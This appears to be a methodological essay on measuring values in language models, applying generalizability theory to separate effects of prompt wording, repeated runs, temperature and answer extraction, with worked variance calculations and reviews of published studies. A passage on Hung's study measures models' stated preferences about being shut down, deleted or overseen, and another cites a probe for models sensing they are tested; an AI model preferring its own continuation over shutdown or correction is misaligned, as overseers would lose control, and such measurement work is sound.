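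The confidence intervals are too narrow for a general claim about prompts. Haase and colleagues give an interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the share of variance in originality explained by prompts, but they resampled only runs within each combination of model and prompt. The interval measures how much the share would vary if they ran the same ten prompts again. A different set of ten could easily give a very different share.

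### Why reruns can't test wording

That interval is a mild case of the opposite mistake, treating repeated runs as evidence about wording. Rerunning one prompt measures only the sampler's randomness for that prompt. For the item on which a model agrees 90% of the time under wording 1 and 10% under wording 2, a thousand runs of wording 1 would give 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point, but no evidence of the 10% rate under wording 2.

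Extra runs can even make the conclusion worse. Suppose that a researcher picks one wording of the invented item at random, runs it $n$ times, and calculates a 95% confidence interval from the spread between runs. If the goal is the mean over all wordings, the interval is too narrow because it leaves out the wording variance of 0.04:

| Runs of one wording | Half-width of the interval | Chance that it contains the mean over wordings |
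|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 88% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 20% |

Adding runs shrinks the interval around the mean for one wording, which usually differs from the mean over all wordings. Messing found the same pattern in simulations that added items instead of runs, and noted that the confidence intervals in current practice reflect, at best, repeated sampling at identical settings. The narrow interval is correct if the researcher only wants to know about that one wording, because a product uses it word for word.

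Zhu makes the same point about language models that grade other models' replies. He says that agreement across repeated samples, a tempting substitute for a study of phrasing, measures only decoding noise.

In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten questions used to place countries on a map of cultural values. They ran one prompt ten times and tried 30 versions of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer to each question in all ten runs. But when asked how justifiable homosexuality is, on a scale from 1 to 10, it answered 25 of the 29 other versions differently from the original.

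Nguyen and Ahmad describe the settings for this model as fully deterministic, so the ten reruns were almost guaranteed to agree, and they treat its run variance of zero as a lower bound. The prompt versions also differed in more than wording. Some were friendly and others combative, and they told the model to answer as an average person, a typical person or a world citizen. Even so, a researcher who relied on the ten reruns would have had no warning that changing the prompt could so easily change the answer.

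The study's summary measure adds the standard deviation between runs to the standard deviation between prompt versions, then divides the sum by the spread between models. The GPT-4o models answered each version once at their default temperature, so their spread between versions already contains run noise, and the sum counts that noise twice. For the invented item, the sum would be 0.83 + 0.85 = 1.68, when the true combined standard deviation is 0.85. Of the 117 combinations of model and question, 49 had more noise than signal by this measure. Only eight of these involve the two GPT-4o models, so double counting can't explain most of them. The measure has a different problem for the open-weight models, because their runs used temperature 1 and their prompt versions used temperature 0.

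### Comparing reruns with rewordings

A fair comparison samples both at the same settings. For two-option answers, the calculation is simple. If a model agrees with probability $p_1$ under one wording and $p_2$ under another, the chance that one answer to each will differ is

$$p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2) + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

The first two terms sum to the average chance that two runs of the same wording differ. The disagreement rate between wordings minus the rate within wordings therefore equals the average of $(p_1-p_2)^2$, which is twice the wording variance. On the item with 90% and 10% agreement, two runs of the same wording differ 18% of the time and two runs of different wordings differ 82% of the time, a gap of 64 points, or 0.8 squared. If both wordings are at 50%, both rates are 50% and the gap is zero. Unlike the entropy measure, this measure has no small-sample bias.

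*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for questions with correct answers. Four models answered questions from three tests of knowledge and mathematics, with each question worded seven ways and each wording sampled five times at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, answers differed in correctness significantly more often between wordings than between repeated samples of the same wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the answers right, so correctness could vary very little.

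For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% within them. Half the difference between these rates gives a wording variance of 0.053, and half the lower rate gives a run variance of 0.033. Wording therefore caused about 62% of the variation on a typical question. Sampling one wording five times also overstated reliability. Using a different wording for each of the five attempts lowered the chance that all of them would be correct by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points.

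Moral judgments may behave differently, because there is no correct answer to keep them stable. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Across the four models, repeated runs of the unedited story disagreed in 4% to 13% of cases, so the researchers conclude that the effect of small edits is largely within this noise.

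That conclusion may slightly understate the effect of the edits. The paper defines self-agreement as three identical verdicts in three runs, but it counts an edit as changing the verdict if one new answer differs from the most common of the three. The first measure picks up more noise because three runs have more chances to disagree. If a model gives its usual verdict 95% of the time, three runs will disagree in 14% of cases, while a new answer will differ from the most common one in only about 6%. If the range of 4% to 13% uses the three-run definition, noise alone would change fewer verdicts than the range suggests, and part of the 7.5% could be a real effect of the edits. The result for point of view is much too large for this to matter.

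The models also changed their verdicts after an edit most often on the stories where repeated runs disagreed, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since a verdict that varies between runs will sometimes change by chance when the story is edited. To find out whether uncertain judgments are also more sensitive to wording, a researcher would have to run each edited story several times and subtract each story's run-to-run noise.

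## A variance model with decoding and extraction as separate facets

When the temperature and extraction method are fixed, subtracting run noise from the spread between wordings separates variation due to wording from variation between repeated runs. A study that also varies the temperature or the extraction method needs a larger variance model, with a term for each factor it varies.

### Generalizability theory

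*Generalizability theory*, a framework from psychology that Lee Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972, treats a score as one draw from all the scores a researcher could have obtained under other acceptable conditions. The average of all those scores is the *universe score*. The *object of measurement* is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, here usually the model.

A *generalizability study* collects scores under many combinations of conditions and estimates a *variance component* for each facet and each combination of facets. A *decision study* then uses those components to calculate how precise a planned measurement would be. Education researchers use generalizability theory to find out how much an exam mark depends on the rater or the task. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and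 AI raters of a Chinese language exam.

### The terms of the model

Let $Y$ be the score when model $m$ answers item $i$ in wording $w$ at temperature $t$ on run $r$, and extraction method $e$ reads the reply. Then

$$Y_{miwtre} = \mu + M_m + I_i + W_w + T_t + E_e + \text{interactions} + R_{r(miwt)} + \delta_{re(miwt)}$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mu$ | The average over all conditions |
| $M_m$ | How far one model's average lies from $\mu$ |
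| $I_i$ | How much more or less agreement an item attracts from all models |
| $W_w$ | The shift that a wording causes in all models and items |
| $T_t$ | The shift that a temperature causes |
| $E_e$ | The shift that an extraction method causes |
| $R_{r(miwt)}$ | The chance difference between replies to the same prompt |
| $\delta_{re(miwt)}$ | What is peculiar to one method's reading of one reply |

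With five facets, the variance model has 26 possible interactions. The interaction between model and item is a language model's profile of values, which is often what the researcher wants to know. An interaction between model and extraction would arise if a judge misread one model's style more often than another's. An interaction between temperature and extraction would arise if high temperatures broke the answer format and a pattern rule then missed the answers.

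The brackets in $R_{r(miwt)}$ mean that runs are *nested* within a cell, which is one combination of model, item, wording and temperature. The third run of one wording doesn't correspond to the third run of another, so "run 3" has no effect of its own. The term has no subscript $e$ because extraction methods applied to the same reply all share its chance difference.

Wordings may also be nested within items, as when a researcher rephrases each item separately and one item's wordings have no counterparts in the others. If the researcher instead puts every item into the same set of templates, wordings and items are *crossed*, and the researcher can check whether a template shifts the scores on all the items together.

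Suppose a model answers a forty-item scale three times in a single template, and each item has the invented item's run variance of 0.69 and wording variance of 0.04. If the template shifts each item independently, the standard error of the scale's mean is 0.08. If it shifts all forty items by the same amount, the standard error is 0.21, and adding more items of the same kind barely reduces it.

### Fixed and random facets

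A facet is *random* if its levels in the study represent others that could have been used instead, and *fixed* if the conclusions cover only the levels in the study. In a decision study, the variance from a random facet shrinks as the researcher adds levels. The effect of a fixed facet is a difference between specific conditions, and more data does not reduce it.

Researchers usually treat wordings and items as random, because they want conclusions that hold beyond the particular ones in a study, such as its six templates. A researcher who only wants a score on one established questionnaire can treat its items as fixed. Haase and colleagues point to the "fixed-effect fallacy", a known mistake in experimental psychology in which researchers analyse a sample of stimuli as if it were the whole population.

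Temperature is usually treated as a fixed facet. Messing's reasons are that researchers choose temperatures deliberately, so there is no population of temperatures to sample, and that the effects are too nonlinear for one setting to predict another. The invented item's mean, for example, is higher at 0.5 than at either 0 or 1. More runs would measure the gap of 0.17 between 0.5 and 1 more precisely, but they wouldn't remove it. The average of the means at those two settings, 3.19, isn't the model's mean at either one.

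The run variance also rises with temperature, from 0.37 at temperature 0.5 to 0.69 at temperature 1. A model that pools the two temperatures should therefore estimate a separate run variance for each, which Messing's framework allows.

Extraction is usually treated as a fixed facet for the same reason. A study can report that a judge's scores average 0.2 points higher than a pattern rule's, and readers can decide which method suits their purpose.

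### What the design has to include

Each wording needs several runs, because with one score per cell, the highest-order interaction cannot be separated from run noise. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate classroom transcripts on several tasks under several prompting strategies. They acknowledge that their remainder term mixes the four-way interaction with noise.

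Repeated runs help only if the analysis uses them. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) has an index for repeated runs, but its main model has no interaction terms. Any interaction effects therefore end up in the residual, which the paper warns against describing as pure repeat noise.

Every text extractor should read the same replies. Suppose that a pattern rule and a judge both read 100 replies to the invented item, and that the judge's score is one point higher on five of them. The average difference is 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.02. If each method read a separate set of 100 replies, the standard error would be 0.12, and the difference would be too small to detect. Each method would need about 2,900 separate replies to match the precision of the 100 shared ones. Chetvergov and colleagues followed this rule by running five scoring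 pipelines over identical answers.

A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Running each judge at least twice on every reply separates that noise from stable differences between judges.

Scores from token probabilities belong in a separate analysis because they have almost no run variance. If half the data came from first-token scores and half from sampled text, a pooled estimate of the invented item's run variance would be about 0.35, which is too high for the first-token scores and too low for the sampled text. The researcher can instead compute a first-token score for each wording and compare it with the average text score for that wording. Label probabilities read after reasoning are an exception and need their own run component.

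### Yes/no answers and ordered scales

For yes/no answers, run variance depends on the average answer, so it can't be constant, as the variance model has assumed so far. If a language model agrees with probability $p$, the run variance is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% agreement and about 0.05 at 95%.

Percentages also run out of room near the ends. A wording that raises agreement from 50% to 62% adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The same addition takes an item from 95% to 97%. A model of percentages would treat this as an interaction between item and wording, while a *logit model*, which works in log-odds, needs only one wording effect:

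$$\ln\frac{p_{miwte}}{1-p_{miwte}} = \mu + M_m + I_i + W_w + T_t + E_e + \text{interactions}$$

The equation has no separate variance term for run noise, because $p$ already determines it. To calculate shares of variance, analysts conventionally assign the noise a variance of $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. If they apply several extraction methods to each reply, the equation also needs a term for the reply, because the results for the same reply aren't independent.

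The choice of scale can greatly change each source's share of the variance. In Messing's safety data, where judges called 94% of replies safe, disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for 44% of the variance in the ordinary model and 87% in the logit model, while run noise accounted for 28% and 2%. Messing keeps the ordinary model for decision studies because it gives standard errors in percentage points. The shares shouldn't be applied to data with a different average, which makes it hard to compare value items that range from evenly split to nearly unanimous.

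Ordered answers, such as the four options of the invented item, suit a *cumulative logit model*. It places each prompt on a hidden scale, with cut-offs between the options, here at −2.94, −1.39 and 0.62. A wording that moves the prompt's position up by 0.5 changes the response distribution from 5%, 15%, 45% and 35% to 3%, 10%, 40% and 47%. This single shift accounts for both the rise in the mean from 3.10 to 3.31 and the fall in the run variance from 0.69 to 0.60. The model would fit badly if a wording pushed answers towards both ends of the scale at once.

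### The generalizability coefficient

The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between the objects of measurement. For models that each answer one item in $n_w$ wordings with $n_r$ runs per wording, at one temperature and with one extraction method, it is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MW}^2}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma_R^2}{n_w n_r}}$$

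Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between the models' universe scores, $\sigma_{MW}^2$ is the variance from wordings that affect some models more than others, and $\sigma_R^2$ is the run variance. The coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores in this study and their scores in a repeat with new wordings and runs. Dropping the wording term gives the earlier formula for the correlation between two sets of runs.

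Suppose again that the models' true means on the invented item have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the whole wording variance of 0.04 is specific to each model. One answer per model gives a coefficient of 0.26. With only one wording, the coefficient could never exceed 0.86, even with unlimited runs.

A wording that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change the models' ranking, so it doesn't affect this coefficient. The shift does matter for claims about the level of a score, such as "this model agrees on average", so for those researchers use the *dependability coefficient*, $\Phi$, which counts shared shifts as error.

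### How to spend 120 calls

A researcher who can afford 120 calls on one item has to decide how to divide them between wordings and runs. With a wording variance of 0.04 and a run variance of 0.69, the standard error of the model's mean over wordings is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.04}{n_w} + \frac{0.69}{n_w n_r}}$$

The second fraction is always 0.69/120, so only the number of wordings matters. The last column of the table gives the typical error in an estimate of the wording variance, assuming roughly normal scores.

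| Wordings | Runs per wording | Standard error of the mean | Typical error in the wording variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.21 | No estimate possible |
| 6 | 20 | 0.111 | 0.047 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.047 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.080 | 0.095 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.078 | No estimate possible |

Using 12 wordings instead of one cuts the standard error by more than half. Increasing the number from 12 to 120 reduces it by less than a fifth and requires writing another 108 wordings that preserve the item's meaning.

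The design with 120 wordings gives the most precise mean, and the ordinary formula gives the right standard error because each answer is an independent draw of both a wording and a run. But with one run per wording, the researcher can't estimate the run variance. Running each of 60 wordings twice loses almost no precision and lets the researcher estimate it, though poorly. With ten runs of each of 12 wordings, the researcher can estimate the wording variance twice as well, but a good estimate still requires pooling many items.

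For the models in the previous example, the coefficient is 0.85 for the design with one wording, 0.96 for the one with 12 and 0.98 for the one with 120.

### Judges, wordings and temperatures in Messing's data

Messing fits a variance model of this kind, with terms for item, wording, temperature and model, their two-way interactions, and repeated calls. He notes that a study that varied the extraction method could add it as another fixed factor.

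He applied the model to four sets of data. In the first, three judges assessed the 141 safety replies described earlier, using five wordings of the instruction, three temperatures and eight repeats, for 50,760 calls. In the two political sets, the same judges assessed 150 free-text replies on ideological topics, rating how conservative each reply was from 1 to 5 in one set and comparing replies in pairs in the other. In the last set, three models answered 200 MMLU questions.

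| Source of variance | Safety verdicts | Political ratings | Political comparisons | MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 22% | 72% | 13% | 50% |
| Judge (for MMLU, the tested model) | Under 1% | 2% | 21% | Under 1% |
| Item × judge or tested model | 44% | 13% | 30% | 21% |
| Item × wording | 4% | 3% | 4% | 8% |
| Repeated calls | 28% | 9% | 31% | 20% |

The average shift from one wording to another accounted for less than 1.5% in every set. Temperature also made very little difference. Messing treats the wording figures as lower bounds, because a language model wrote the paraphrases and they may resemble one another more than wordings from different researchers would.

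A judge that reads written replies is an extraction method, so the first three columns describe extraction from fixed text, and their repeated calls are repeated readings by a judge. These columns don't measure how much the original models' replies would have varied from run to run. In MMLU, the repeated calls go to the tested models, but the questions have correct answers. Applying any of these shares to value items is an inference. The political ratings are closest to value items, since a value study could score written answers in exactly that way.

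The two political columns also illustrate how much the form of the judgment matters. Most of the variance came from the replies when judges rated them one at a time, but the judges became a major source when they compared pairs. Depending on wording and temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the first reply in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. Messing calls the overall average of 34% a numerical average of three incompatible answers. He also cautions that the contrast isn't a clean test of the scoring rule, because the two procedures ask the question differently.

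According to the decision studies, moving from one judge and one wording to three of each, without repeats, would cut the standard error for the safety data by 49% but require nine times as many measurements. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only a further 3% and require 120 times the original number. On MMLU, using the budget for new questions first and then for new wordings halved the estimation error compared with the usual single wording.

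Leaving these sources out made confidence intervals far too narrow. For the political ratings, 95% intervals from a single combination of judge, wording and temperature contained the overall average only 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for the other sources.

### Five ways of asking models what they prefer

The closest application to values is *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), which studied what eight models prefer for themselves. It covered 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations and being free to leave a distressing exchange. It asked each model about each outcome using five instruments, and ran each instrument five times at temperature 1.

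Of the five instruments, one was a forced choice between two outcomes, and another asked the model to predict its own choice. Two were "ramps", in which the model collected points while a stated penalty rose, and the score was the penalty level at which it stopped. One ramp described the level in numbers and the other in words. The fifth instrument asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. Because the scores had different units, Hung standardised them within each combination of model and instrument. This removes differences in average level, so the object of measurement is a model's profile across the outcomes.

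Hung's analysis needed a score in every cell, and three models had gaps. Hermes, a variant of Llama, often hit the length limit. Claude's usable answers all gave an exchange rate of zero, which left no profile to score. The published totals imply that Llama lost only about five of its 375 scores, yet the analysis dropped it entirely. A method that tolerates missing cells, such as Messing's, could have kept Llama, although no method can recover answers that a model systematically declines to give.

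For the remaining five models, these were the components that bear on a model's profile:

| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| Model × outcome (the profile that all instruments share) | 0.0279 |
| Model × instrument × outcome (changes in the profile with the instrument) | 0.1963 |
| Repeated runs | 0.3279 |

The instrument-dependent part makes up 0.1963/(0.0279 + 0.1963) = 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's profile from another's. Noisy estimation could account for some of that share, so Hung simulated data in which the instrument made no difference. The same calculation on the simulated data gave 28% on average and at most 44%. Removing any one instrument or model from the real data left the share between 78% and 93%.

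With five instruments and five runs, the generalizability coefficient is

$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + \dfrac{0.1963}{5} + \dfrac{0.3279}{25}} = 0.348$$

The coefficient is 0.051 with a single instrument and a single run. Doubling the runs would raise the coefficient from 0.348 to 0.378, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to 0.415. Doubling the instruments instead would raise it to 0.516, and reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

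The figure of 38 holds only if new instruments would be like random draws from the same population as the first five. Hung's results make that doubtful. Forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), and the two ramps agreed well with each other (0.86), but forced choice was unrelated to the numerical ramp (0.01). The instruments seem to fall into groups that give similar rankings, and adding more instruments from the same group could raise the calculated coefficient without making the result more general.

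The coefficient also differed greatly between outcomes, which the average doesn't show. For human oversight it was 0.894, so the models' relative positions stayed mostly the same when the instrument changed. It was zero for weight deletion, memory, reduced computing power and leaving a distressing exchange, which means that the five instruments together couldn't be used to distinguish the models on these outcomes. This doesn't show that the models were indifferent to them.

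The instruments differ in wording, answer format and scoring, and Hung used only one wording of each, so the 87.6% cannot be attributed to extraction alone. The same problem affects a safety-test comparison in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). Switching otherwise identical items from multiple choice to open-ended questions changed the safety score by about 5 to 20 percentage points, but the scoring also changed, from answer extraction to a judge. Another check in that study isolates extraction, because rescoring the same replies with a keyword rule for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

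Hung's data allow a small check of the same kind. When he used a different formula to find the stopping point on the ramps, the instrument-dependent share was 90.9% instead of 87.6%. But the formula failed on 30% of the scores, and he had to drop two instruments as a result, so the comparison is rough.

### When extraction should count as random

If a claim specifies its extraction method, as in "When GPT-4o judges this model's written answers, the average is 3.4", extraction is fixed and the uncertainty need not account for other methods. The claim "This model leans towards tradition" specifies no method. If several methods would have been equally acceptable, the uncertainty should include the choice among them, which means treating extraction as random.

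*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much difference the implementation can make. It studied probes, which read a model's internal activations instead of its answers, here to detect whether the model senses that it is being tested. Noël wrote 12 implementations that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to discard. The choice of implementation accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. The coefficient was 0.526 with the implementation held fixed and 0.041 when it could vary. Value scores may be less fragile than probes, but two programmers who each write a pattern rule from the same methods section also have to choose details that the section leaves open.

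Treating extraction as random makes sense only for methods meant to measure the same thing, as three capable judges with the same instructions might be. A model can put most of its label probability on "agree" and then write a refusal, so a first-token score and a judge's rating of a written paragraph measure different things, and their average would describe neither. Averaging also doesn't remove any bias the methods share.

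Most studies also compare too few methods to estimate the variation between them precisely. With three judges whose average scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation between judges runs from about half the estimate to six times it. Gringras, who combined four safety benchmarks for six models, found a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 with an interval from 0 to 0.879.

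Messing's model treats a judge's average shift as fixed, so the researcher reports it. It treats the judge's disagreements with other judges about particular replies as random, so the error they cause shrinks as judges are added. The same split would suit value studies. Token probabilities, pattern rules and judges would be separate fixed conditions, and the individual judges or pattern rules within a condition would be random if the study had enough of them.

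### Value studies that cross some of the facets

Several published studies have crossed some of the three facets (wording, repeated runs and extraction), but none appears to have crossed all three on value items and then estimated the variance components.

Shen and colleagues came closest, with three families of extraction methods and three prompt styles. They sampled ten replies per prompt, so someone could separate run noise from the effect of the prompt for the text method without new model calls.

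Other designs use many more prompts. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) crosses four parts of the prompt, including the phrasing of the item and the symbols for the options, to produce 625 versions of each personality item. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) crosses the direction of a moral question with the order of the answers, and adds versions with neutral labels. A "yes" can reflect approval of the action, a preference for the word or a preference for whichever option comes first, and the crossing separates these. Both designs measure the effects of wording in much more detail than six templates can, but the facets they cross all belong to the prompt, whereas decoding and extraction come after it.

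*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias, varies eight design choices, including the format of the answer labels. Testing every combination would take millions of evaluations per model, so the study uses a sample of them. The sample gives a good estimate of each choice's average effect but doesn't identify every interaction between choices, a limitation noted in the paper.

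*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) checks its facets one at a time. Across five wordings, the standard deviation was 9.3% of the mean for scores on a 40-item value questionnaire and 2.5% for choices in everyday scenarios. The paper then repeats the scenarios at two other temperatures. Checking facets separately can miss interactions between them. In Libovický's experiment, for example, the average penalty for greedy decoding was larger when models reasoned first, which a study can detect only by testing both decoding methods with both answer formats.

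The missing study would need only 2,400 replies per model, from forty items in six shared templates with five runs at each of two temperatures. Pattern rules could extract the answers with almost no compute, and having three judges each read every reply once would add 7,200 short calls. First-token scores, where the provider offers them, would take another 240 calls.

A pilot can be even smaller, though Messing recommends at least 30 items, three wordings and five runs (450 calls at a single temperature). In his political data, a pilot with 30 items and three wordings ranked the main sources of variance correctly, but for the ratings it underestimated the variance of the final average by about a quarter.
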